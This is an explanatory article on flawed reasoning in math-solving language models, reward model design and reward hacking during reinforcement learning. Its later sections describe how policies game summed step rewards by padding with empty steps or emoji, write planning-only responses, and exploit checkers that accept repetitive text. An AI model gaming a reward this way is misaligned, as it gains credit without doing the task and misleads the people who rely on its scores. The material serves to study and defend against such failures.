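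Gemini rejected 41 of the 251 sound solutions from this model, about 16%. Such rejections probably do little to exaggerate this gap, because a question counts as solved if a single solution passes, and Gemini would rarely reject every one of several sound solutions. Gemini also accepted 8 of the 152 flawed solutions, about 5%, and these errors build up over many attempts. If a question has 20 flawed solutions with right answers and Gemini judges each independently, it will accept at least one about 66% of the time. Its errors are probably not independent, since the same flaw tends to recur, but with over a thousand attempts Verified Pass@N could well be too high.

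### Right answers without written reasoning

To find out where the right answer comes from when a solution contains a miracle step, Mang and colleagues made the model give its final answer without writing any steps. For each problem, they collected the top 64 candidate answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each token instead of drawing tokens at random.

The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the collection. It was among them for 83% of problems where the model's written solutions contained miracle steps, and 63% of problems where the solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues infer that the model often has access to the answer independently of its written reasoning, and that memorization is a likely contributor. The model's original training text may have included the question and its answer, and the model may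 have retained the answer but not the derivation.

They consider three other explanations:

- **The problems are simple.** Perhaps the model can solve them without writing anything down. Mang and colleagues think this unlikely, because even with written reasoning the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems on a single attempt.
- **The answers are easy to guess.** With AIME's 1,000 possible answers, 64 different blind guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, which are harder still to guess.
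- **The model estimates the answer from cues in the question.** Mang and colleagues reply that the candidates cover wide ranges specific to each problem, and that if estimation were the main factor, the right answer should turn up much less often on OlympiadBench than on AIME. They describe the rates across collections as comparable.

Their evidence does least to rule out estimation. One AIME question asks how many starting positions up to 2024 let the second player win a game. The right answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The listed candidates include 1012 (a half of 2024), 506 (a quarter), 1518 (three quarters), 675 (about a third) and 404 (about a fifth). Some, such as 1012, are too large to be AIME answers. A model that tries simple fractions of a number in the question would produce a list much like this without having memorized anything.

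The comparison between 83% and 63% doesn't settle whether the model memorized the answers either. A miracle step reaches the right answer without deriving it, and any shortcut to that answer, not just memory, would make it more likely to appear when the model answers directly. The taxonomy also contains only 21 solutions with miracle steps, so if the test used those, the 20-point difference amounts to about four solutions. And appearing anywhere among 64 candidates is a loose test of memorization, since a firmly memorized answer should come near the top.

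Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorization is only a correlation and that all three alternatives may contribute. Questions written after the model's training data was collected would be a better test, because the model couldn't have memorized their answers. The experiment does show that this model can often produce the right answer without a written derivation. When it does, a correctness-only reward also reinforces any derivation the model adds, valid or not. A later section takes up the separate question of whether the written reasoning causes the answer in ordinary use.

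### Flawed successes by stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four of the strongest models available in September 2025. Each model answered 32 questions once, and human annotators read every solution.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

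These rates come from 32 questions that the researchers chose because the small model had answered each correctly at least once in 32 attempts, always with flawed reasoning. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

These rates are imprecise even for these questions. Four flawed solutions out of 29 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 32%. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so brief that they were sometimes hard to assess, which may have raised its count of flawed solutions.

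The published examples are mostly gaps in rigor. In a geometry problem with four points on a line, all the models overlooked that the points could lie in different orders. In another, Gemini and Claude listed cases, noticed that a sequence seemed to repeat, and relied on the repetition without proving it. GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator could be zero. Someone grading a proof would object to these gaps, though someone who wanted only the number might not.

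### Full proofs by 2026 models

Much of the evidence on models released in 2026 comes from problems that require a full proof. Graders mark the argument, so a right conclusion without a valid derivation earns little or no credit.

In early 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* tested leading reasoning models on that year's six USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problems, within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rivalled top human competitors in contests that check only the final answer, earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

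Results had changed a year later. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, an evaluation platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. The table gives its results for four models. The last column comes from BrokenArXiv, a test of how models respond when told to prove a false statement. A model succeeds if it recognizes that the statement is false or admits that it has no proof.

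| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

Subtracting a model's proof score from its final-answer score doesn't measure how often its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the difference would be negative. The two scores come from different problems. The proof score is from USAMO, while the final-answer column includes problems that the researchers selected because at least one, and sometimes all, of the models they tested in 2025 had failed to solve them. A low proof score can also come from an honest but incomplete attempt.

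Comparing models within each column is safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points above GPT-5.4 on final answers but about 21 points below it on proofs, so a high final-answer score doesn't guarantee good proofs. MathArena's researchers caution that a contest of six problems is too small to rank models reliably. Still, a model that scores 98% on olympiad proofs probably reaches few of its right answers on easier contests through faulty reasoning, though it may argue less carefully when only the final answer is graded. Right answers with flawed reasoning could be more common in models with lower proof scores, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

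BrokenArXiv tests whether models claim to prove false statements, which olympiad scores don't measure. Researchers took its 87 statements from recent papers and altered them to be false, so any complete proof a model offers must contain an error. The judge only has to decide whether the model claims to have a proof, and manual checks found its decisions almost perfectly accurate. GPT-5.4 wrote excellent olympiad proofs but handled fewer than 40% of these statements correctly. Models that can write sound proofs may still write unsound ones when given a conclusion that has no valid proof.

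Proof scores also depend on the graders. For USAMO 2026, three models graded each solution and people then reviewed the results. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs received 66.1% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9% from Claude Opus 4.6 itself, and 47.0% from GPT-5.4. The final score after human review was also 47.0%, close to the three models' combined verdict of 46.4%, but the two scores are not fully independent because the reviewers started from the automatic grades.

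A grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be inaccurate. For example, a grader that gave every proof one point too many would have a perfect correlation but pass too many proofs. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used an automatic proof grader whose scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores, and warned that the grader could be less accurate on proofs written by AI.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff, to the proofs from the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The system kept searching after the competition run ended and found a later proof for Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking schemes, gave that proof 4 of 7 points.

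Results also depend on the score a proof needs to pass. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passes a proof at 6 points out of 7, while *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) normally requires all 7 and finds that the measured accuracy of most judges changes when 6 is enough. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) uses a stricter standard than either, in which graders gave IMO 2026 solutions 7 points for a complete argument and none if any essential step lacked a proof. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under this standard, while the weaker models in the test never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs.

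First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished problems from the mathematicians' own work. Grading the solutions takes considerable expert labor, which Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, called "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. In the second batch of ten problems, graded in June 2026, referees accepted six solutions from ProofCouncil, a system that makes many model calls per problem, and rejected two. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems in its analysis.

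In the third batch, published in October 2026, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Under the new rules, an incorrect proof can receive a negative score, while a blank or an openly partial result receives zero. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed three problems, but according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) it declined to submit answers for five others. Two of its five submissions fell short, so at most two of its seven failures were flawed proofs.

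## How is a learned score of reasoning built, and what does it measure?

R1-Zero's training run needed rewards for about 5.3 million responses, far more than human graders could read. A learned reward model can score them automatically. It is usually a language model adapted to output a number and trained on labeled solutions. Its scores therefore depend on what the labels record and how the model generalizes to new solutions.

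### Outcome reward models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K together with an early outcome reward model. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. A second GPT-3 model then learned to predict the label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its training reduced the squared error between the label and the predicted score r:

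L = (r − y)²

They added the usual loss for predicting the next token, which improved the results. Many later models use cross-entropy instead of squared error:

L = −[ y·log r + (1 − y)·log(1 − r) ]

The model minimizes either loss by giving each solution a score equal to the probability that its answer is right, given what the model can detect in the question and solution.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions, like responses B and E to the problem about Sam's dimes, reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still get the positive label. Such labels can reward sound reasoning only through generalization. If the model recognizes E's rounding method but can't determine whether 8 is correct, its best score for E is the share of similar solutions that end in right answers. In the earlier example, that share was 75%, compared with 95% for sound reasoning. But a model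 that can check the answer should score both E and a sound solution with the same answer close to 100%.

Cobbe and colleagues show one case where the generalization worked. Their 175-billion-parameter model gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. They picked the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also found that a small reward model could rank a much larger model's solutions well, and suggest that the small model may rely on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly.

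After every token, their model predicts the whole solution's label. Partway through a solution, the best prediction is the chance that the model writing it will reach the right answer. A model that predicts this chance is called a value model. It can give a high score to an invalid step if the solution is still likely to reach the right answer.

### Step labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the individual steps of solutions. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and it makes progress. A neutral step is also correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. To qualify, they had to agree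 with the researchers on at least 75% of the test items.

The process reward model predicts a label at the end of each step, and training maximizes the probability of the human label. With only two labels, this is the cross-entropy loss summed over the steps:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ·log rₜ + (1 − yₜ)·log(1 − rₜ) ]

Here yₜ is the label for step t and rₜ is its predicted score. Labellers usually stopped at the first negative step. For response E, a labeller should accept the statement that sharing equally splits each lot in two, reject "half of 9 is about 4 and half of 7 is about 4", and stop there. The correct final answer doesn't change the label.

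PRM800K, however, contains relatively few solutions like E. To make the best use of the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer. A model trained on this data has to apply what it learned from errors in solutions with wrong answers to errors in solutions with correct ones.

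### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To estimate it, a second model, the completer, takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. If k of N continuations reach the right answer, the two possible labels are

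soft label = k / N

hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

The training loss is the same cross-entropy over steps, but the labels now record whether continuations from a step reach the correct answer. After E's rounding step, nearly every continuation will add 4 and 4. If seven of eight continuations reach the correct answer, 8, the step gets a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1, even though it is wrong. If Sam's father gave him 9 dimes instead of 7, the rounding errors would no longer cancel, and the same step would get a low soft label.

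A hard label can also be wrong because one continuation happens to reach the right answer despite a bad step. Suppose the completer recovers from the opening 9 − 7 = 2 in one attempt out of ten. With eight continuations, there is a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) that at least one succeeds and the bad step is labelled good. More continuations make this error more likely. The opposite error is common on difficult questions. If a sound step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail in 66% of cases and the step is labelled bad.

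Wang and colleagues compared automatic labels with their own judgments on 160 steps from GSM8K. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attribute to false positives.

GSM8K is also an easy test for this method, because few of its solutions with right answers contain flawed steps. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with right answers. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection. Continuation labels often mark flawed reasoning as correct when it often leads to the right answer.

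*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares a process reward model trained on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels to one trained on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The model trained on continuation labels had the higher F1 score on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 74.0 against 68.2. On the Omni-MATH part, it scored 19.8, while the model trained on human labels scored 44.3. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but the model trained on them generalised better to harder problems.

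To fix this, the team also had a larger language model judge every step, and kept only the solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of the data. A model trained on this data clearly beat one trained on all the continuation labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, and uses them to train a model that reads ordinary prose. These labels do not depend on whether the final answer is correct.

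### Pairwise models

Another approach is to train on comparisons. Feng and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, either the right answer or a wrong one and had it write a rationale leading there. They then had the model answer the question from the rationale alone. A rationale counted as good if both answers were right and bad if both were wrong, and they discarded the rest. The reward model learned to score the good rationale y₊ above the bad one y₋ for the same question x:

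L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability that the first rationale is better.

Each training pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. The five responses about Sam's dimes form ten pairs, but only six meet this condition. The loss has no term comparing A with E, so any difference between their scores must come from generalization. In two of the six pairs, B over C and E over C, the response labeled better has the worse reasoning.

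A pair of rationales may contain little information about reasoning. In one of the paper's example prompts, both rationales state that a pear is less dense than water and that less dense objects float, but one concludes that a pear would float and the other that it would sink. A reward model can tell them apart from the last word alone.

The loss also depends only on differences between scores for the same question. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where c can be any number for each question, leaves it unchanged:

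[ r(x, y₊) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y₋) + c(x) ] = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

With the invented scores used earlier, 0.2 for B and 1.5 for C, the pair B over C has a loss of 1.54, because the model ranks them in the wrong order. Subtracting 3 from all five scores makes them all negative, but the loss is still 1.54.

A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning, and a higher score on one question than on another doesn't imply better reasoning. The shift does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's average cancels it. It matters when trainers compare the learned score with a fixed number, such as a checker's reward of 1.

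Feng and colleagues mention a second loss term that penalizes extreme scores, although their printed formula omits it. Such a term would limit the shift. If it penalized squared scores, for example, the penalty would be lowest when each question's scores averaged zero. But then a set of excellent rationales for one question would score no higher on average than a set of poor ones for another.

### Combining step scores

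Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to get one score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying also tends to give longer solutions lower scores. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. *Math-Shepherd* instead uses the lowest step score as the solution's score.

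Zhang and colleagues point out that neither the product nor the minimum of the step scores suits a model trained on continuation labels, because each score already estimates the chance of a right final answer. Suppose one solution scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, while another scores 0.6 throughout. The product and the minimum both favor the second solution, although the first is now much more likely to be right. The last score ranks them correctly. In the team's tests, the last score worked better for models trained on continuation labels, while the product and minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

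Using only the last score discards the information that process reward models were designed to provide. The table shows invented scores for the three steps of response E.

| Training labels | Step scores for E | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Continuations | 0.95, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The first model detects the rounding error, but its last score doesn't reflect it. The second model misses the error entirely, so no rule for combining its scores can recover it.

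Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can also amount to judging its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the openly available models they examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were often ranking solutions by their answers.

### Choosing among solutions

Researchers have mostly evaluated these scores by best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks one of N solutions and a checker grades its final answer. Lightman and colleagues used models built on GPT-4 and sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their process reward model picked a solution with the correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent school examinations and competitions, with 100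 solutions each, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which smaller reward models learned from the same solutions with different labels. Step labels from the large process reward model worked best, followed by its labels for whole solutions, and then by whole-solution labels based on the final answer. As Lightman and colleagues suggest, the large model's whole-solution labels probably did better than the final-answer labels because they rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

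*Math-Shepherd* found a similar advantage without human labels. Its process reward model reached 44.5% on MATH-500 when choosing among 256 solutions from LLaMA2-70B, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for picking the most common answer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Best-of-N also has a basic weakness as a test of reasoning, because it checks only the chosen solution's final answer. If the candidates are just the near miss C and the flawed success E, only choosing E counts as a success, so a process reward model that correctly penalizes E's method can score worse for it.

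Zhang and colleagues found this conflict in practice. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on different labels, then tested how well each model chose among eight solutions and how well it found errors. The scores for choosing solutions are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Labels | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
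| Human | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are reversed, though the differences in selection are small and none of the three models beat the 66.2% achieved by picking the most common answer. Among 72-billion-parameter models, the outcome reward model reached 68.9% in selection and the team's best process reward model reached 69.3%, but their F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3. A high selection score is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge reasoning. These results are all from mathematics, and selection puts less pressure on the score than training does.

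### Locating errors

ProcessBench tests more directly how well a model judges steps. The task is to find the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions written by twelve models, or report that there is none. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training labelled each solution until three of them agreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three of five annotators agreed, so the benchmark leaves out many of the most disputable cases. It also ignores steps after the first error, because a later step can follow correctly from a wrong premise.

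The most relevant cases here are the 521 solutions with right answers and at least one wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report how often process reward models found the error in each of the four problem collections. Weighting those rates by the number of solutions gives the following overall figures:

- about 4% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels;
- about 33% for the same model trained on PRM800K's human labels;
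- about 66% for the team's own 72-billion-parameter model, which learned from the filtered labels.

Human labels made a large difference, even though most of them came from solutions with wrong answers. But the best of these models still missed a third of the errors, and a correctness-only reward can't detect those errors either.

There is evidence that a model can learn something about individual steps from outcome labels, which describe only the final answer. The outcome reward model had a higher F1 score (38.9) than several process reward models trained on continuation labels, although it was also much larger than most of them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests the idea further with models trained on outcome labels, using the change in score across each step to decide whether the step is wrong.

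Progress since then has been uneven. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a model trained on continuation labels averaged only 27.7, and the paper's alternative automatic labels did better. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports very low scores from automatic pseudo-labels. The strongest model in that comparison, published in September 2026, was still the Qwen team's from January 2025. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids step labels by training a process reward model to reproduce a language model's ability to find errors.

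On PRMBench, a newer benchmark, a model must identify every wrong step, not just the first (*GPRM*, 2026). The benchmark also covers faults such as redundancy. Its problems come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on that dataset from its comparison.

R1 and QwQ-32B outscored the best process reward model on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini had already scored 87.9 in 2024, compared with 56.5 for the best process reward model in that comparison. The strongest models of 2026 would probably score higher, but the proof-grading results in the last section are a better guide to their abilities.

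### Judges that write out their reasoning

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models such as o1-mini have an advantage because they can reason about each step before giving a verdict. The usual process reward model must produce its score immediately. GenPRM, described in *PRO-Step* (2026), combines the two approaches by writing a rationale before it labels each step.

A prompted judge has no training loss for this task. If developers train it, they can have it imitate written critiques or use reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. *LeanPRM* mentions RL Tango, which trains a generative judge of steps from outcome rewards, so the labels again record only whether answers were right.

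Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a list of points to check in solutions to one problem. For Sam's dimes, a rubric might give one point for dividing the dimes exactly in half and another for the answer 8. Response E would get only the second point. A badly written rubric can penalize good work. For example, a rubric that required the intermediate total of 16 would penalize the valid solution 4.5 + 3.5 = 8. Mang and colleagues used problem-specific rubrics to produce the learned score for the second model in their study.

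A written explanation doesn't guarantee that the judge had good grounds for its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested 19 models on pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference and their reasons. GPT-5 split the human reasons into separate points. Each tested model gave a verdict with five reasons, and another model counted how many of the human points those reasons matched, with each reason matching at most one point.

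The best models found only about 40% of the points that humans raised. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly chose the second response. o3 noticed that the first response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini found none of the four points that humans raised, and instead praised the second response for its emoji and for a heading that claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

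A judge might have good reasons that the human annotators didn't mention, so the 40% figure isn't the share of sound verdicts. It also doesn't directly measure how well models judge steps in mathematics, because these were general preference judgments, including creative writing and code. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", a term that usually implies a model is concealing its aims. Their evidence shows correct verdicts with poor reasons, which can occur without concealment.

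Rewarding a judge only for its verdict also rewards poor reasons that happen to accompany a correct verdict, the same problem seen in the policies themselves. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on verdicts alone reduced agreement with human reasons. They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, which was higher when the matching reasons came first. A correct verdict therefore needed good reasons as well, while a wrong one still earned nothing. Agreement with the human reasons rose from 25% to 37%, and accuracy on two benchmarks for judges was 3 and 7 points higher than with verdict-only training. This method needs people to write down their reasons, so it brings back some of the labelling work that automatic methods were meant to avoid.

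## What happens when a model is trained to maximise a learned score?

Best-of-N selection uses a learned score to choose among solutions from a fixed policy, whereas training uses the score to change the policy. The difference matters most for responses that are rare but badly overrated. Suppose one response in a million has an odd feature that makes the reward model score it one point above all the others. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples would select such a response on about one question in a thousand.

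Training can make a rare flawed response common if the reward model overrates it. Suppose the starting model writes such responses about once in a million times, and the reward model scores them one point above the rest. A test set of ordinary solutions would probably not contain one. The ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When β is 0.1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the policy would write these responses about 2% of the time. When β is 0.05, it would write almost nothing else. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through an error in the reward rather than through better work.

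In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that the same reward model worked for selecting solutions but failed in training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the human step labels of PRM800K. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, while taking the most common answer was correct 57.4% of the time. But when they trained a policy to maximize the sum of the model's step scores, the policy collapsed almost immediately. Part of the difference comes from how they combined the scores, since for selection they gave the lowest scores the most weight.

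### Rewarding every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran an early controlled test of summed step scores. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, with a correctness reward and then added different learned scores to it. With a process reward model, a solution with K steps earned

R = 5·c + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K

minus a KL penalty. Here c is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and rₖ is the learned score after step k, which is at most 1. The process reward model learned from continuation labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, with eight continuations per step.

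The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always takes the most probable next token (greedy) and when it draws tokens at random (sampled).

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correctness + outcome reward model | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Correctness + process reward model (after one epoch) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
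| Correctness + process reward model with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correctness + process reward model with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correctness + process reward model with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The outcome reward model made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it only predicts a result that the checker already provides.

Training with the process reward model cut greedy accuracy to less than half that of the untrained model, even though right answers still earned a reward. For example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Because the rewards were summed, each one added to the response's total, which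 reached 146.42.

In the problem about Sam's dimes, seven empty steps could be enough for a wrong response to outscore a right one. If response A's two sound steps score 0.95 each, A earns 5 points for its right answer and 1.9 for its steps, a total of 6.9. Response D is wrong throughout, so its steps might score 0.1 and 0.3. If D adds seven empty steps at 0.95 each, it earns 7.05. A padded version of A would earn even more, but once padding can add over a hundred points, the five for a right answer barely affect training.

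Several repairs don't work. Normalizing the step scores, as DeepSeek did in earlier work, only delayed the failure. Greedy accuracy was 29.66% after two epochs and fell to 12.36% after five. Gao and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty per step on artificially padded solutions, but many of them still scored higher than the original.

Averaging the scores puts a ceiling on the reward but doesn't stop padding from paying. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the exact condition. If k steps have an average score of r̄, and m added steps have an average score of r̄₊, the solution's average changes by

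m / (k + m) · (r̄₊ − r̄)

Padding therefore raises the average score whenever it scores higher than the real steps. If four real steps average 0.70, adding four restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.825. Padding is more likely to help on hard problems, because the real steps may score badly.

### The Clip and Delta corrections

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

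r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

With η at 0.9, "Solve" (0.93) earns 0 and a step that scores 0.20 earns −0.70. No step can earn a positive reward, so adding steps can never raise the total. A long solution without low-scoring steps can reach the maximum total of zero, but so can a response with hardly any steps. Training therefore encourages the policy to solve the problem only if the checker also rewards right answers.

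Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its own score, and the last step gets no learned reward because the checker judges the final answer:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1

r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

In reinforcement learning, a step's credit depends on its return, the sum of all rewards from that step onward. For any step before the last, the sum telescopes:

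(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + (r_K₋₂ − r_K₋₁) + r_K₋₁ = rₖ

Each later score is added once and subtracted once, so the later scores cancel. A step therefore gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, and later padding adds nothing to that credit. The learned reward for the whole solution is r₁, the first step's score, regardless of the solution's length.

Delta still credits each step with its own score, so a step such as "Understand pattern" that scores 0.98 gets more credit than a real step that scores 0.80 if the solution's final answer is the same. Applying Clip first removes this advantage when both scores are above the threshold, because both steps then earn zero.

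Gao and colleagues tested the combination on six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The corrections prevented collapse in all six, but the process reward model added little accuracy over correctness-only training. Greedy accuracy on MATH rose in five models and fell in one, with an average gain of about 0.4 percentage points. Sampled accuracy rose in all six, by about 1.2 points on average. The paper gives no error bars, and gains this small could partly be chance.

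### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues keep the learned scores and change how they count. In their method, called PURE, a solution is worth only as much as its lowest-scoring step. If that is step w, the return for step t is

Gₜ = r_w for t ≤ w

Gₜ = 0 for t > w

Steps up to the worst one share responsibility for it, while later steps have no effect on the minimum. In practice, the researchers use a softer version that multiplies each score by a weight:

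r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The lowest scores get the most weight, and as T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step gets all of it. Training then sums the weighted scores as usual.

The next table shows a nine-step response from one of their training runs to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps state a plan and the other six carry it out, but the answer is wrong. Each step's score is the difference between successive returns. The last two columns show each step's return under ordinary summing and under the softer version with T = 1.

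| Step | Learned score | Summed return | Worst-step return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing makes all three planning steps more likely and every step of the solution less likely. A policy trained on many such responses learns to plan without solving the problem. The worst-step version makes the whole response slightly less likely and discourages step 5, where the first error occurs, the most. With T near zero, steps 1 to 7 would each get −0.70 and the last two would get 0.

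The reward model scored the steps of this response sensibly, so the problem came from summing the scores. According to the researchers' training records, *Logs of PURE*, the policy trained on summed scores averaged about 30% across the benchmarks by step 80, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. With the worst-step method, training on the process reward model alone reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from correctness alone. Training on both rewards reached 53.3%, although Cheng and colleagues report adding only 10% correctness reward.

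The method doesn't stop every kind of hacking. Cheng and colleagues report that it avoids planning-only responses, but they also encountered responses with one step or none. Scoring by the minimum favours short responses, because each additional step is another chance of a low score. To counter this, the researchers changed the baseline they subtract from the rewards. Some runs also collapsed within five updates because the checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct, which no change to the learned score would have prevented.

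### Near-perfect scores with almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested open process reward models under increasing pressure, first with edited solutions, then with text optimized to raise the score, and finally with reinforcement learning. They used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and the 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen team's model. They took a solution's score to be its last step score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and its lowest step score for Qwen.

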